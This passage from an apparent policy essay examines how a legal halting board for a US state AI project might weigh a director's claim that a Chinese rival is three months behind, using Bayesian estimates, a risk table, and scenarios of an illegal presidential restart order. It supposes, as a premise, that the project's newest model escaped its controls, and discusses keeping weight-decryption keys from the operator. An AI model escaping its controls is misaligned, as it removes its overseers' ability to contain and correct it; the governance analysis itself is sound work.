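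The last requirement keeps the halting body from becoming another user of the project's models. The NSA already uses frontier models to find flaws in software, so it would be a poor judge of whether to stop building them, however expert its staff. Board members would need to run models to test them, but only on the project's computers, and the law should forbid any other use.

### A rival three months behind

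Suppose Congress has passed this law, and the board has refused permission since the state project's newest model escaped its controls. The project's director then tells the board that a Chinese project is only three months behind and will take the lead unless training resumes.

The director's claim that a rival is so close is some evidence, but the director would have a reason to make it even if it were false. Suppose the board's members initially think there is a 30 percent chance that the claim is true. They expect the director to make it with 95 percent probability if it is true and 60 percent if it is false. Hearing the claim raises their estimate to about 40 percent.

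In 1944 Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was also the main judge of whether Germany was still building a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan avoids combining these roles by assigning the tracking of rivals to an office strictly separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. If that office confirmed 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, and the board thought a claim was 40 percent likely to be true, the board's estimate would rise to 84 percent if the office confirmed the claim and fall to 13 percent if it did not.

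Next, suppose that restarting carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that a rival really is three months behind and that, if the Americans wait, it will finish its own system, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

| What the board knows | Risk if the project stays stopped | Risk if it restarts and the rival then gives up | Risk if it restarts and the rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|
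| Only the director's claim | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| The tracking office confirms it | 17% | 15% | 29% |
| The tracking office does not confirm it | 3% | 15% | 17% |

Restarting lowers the risk only in the second row, and only if it makes the rival give up. If both projects continue, the world faces the risks of both. The director would have to show that an American lead of three months could stop the Chinese project, which is much harder than showing that the lead exists.

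These figures leave out what else the country might lose if China came first, which many officials would consider the main point. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategy to others. The rival's position would then not affect the board's decision, because it does not change how dangerous the model is. The board would ask for a safety case and refuse when the director could not supply one.

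The president could then ask Congress for a law to restart the work. Checking the claim and holding a vote might take a month, which would cut a three-month lead to two, and the director would rightly object that the procedure was helping China. The government could use that month to tell Beijing what had gone wrong, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends after a pause, share evidence that Chinese experts could check, and offer to negotiate limits on both sides.

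The president might also order the director to restart without permission. The order would be illegal, but guards and engineers who work for the executive branch might obey it. The board could make this harder by keeping some of the keys that unlock the encrypted weights, so that the operator could not load the models without the board's staff. The operator would still have the chips and the researchers, and could begin training a new model from scratch.
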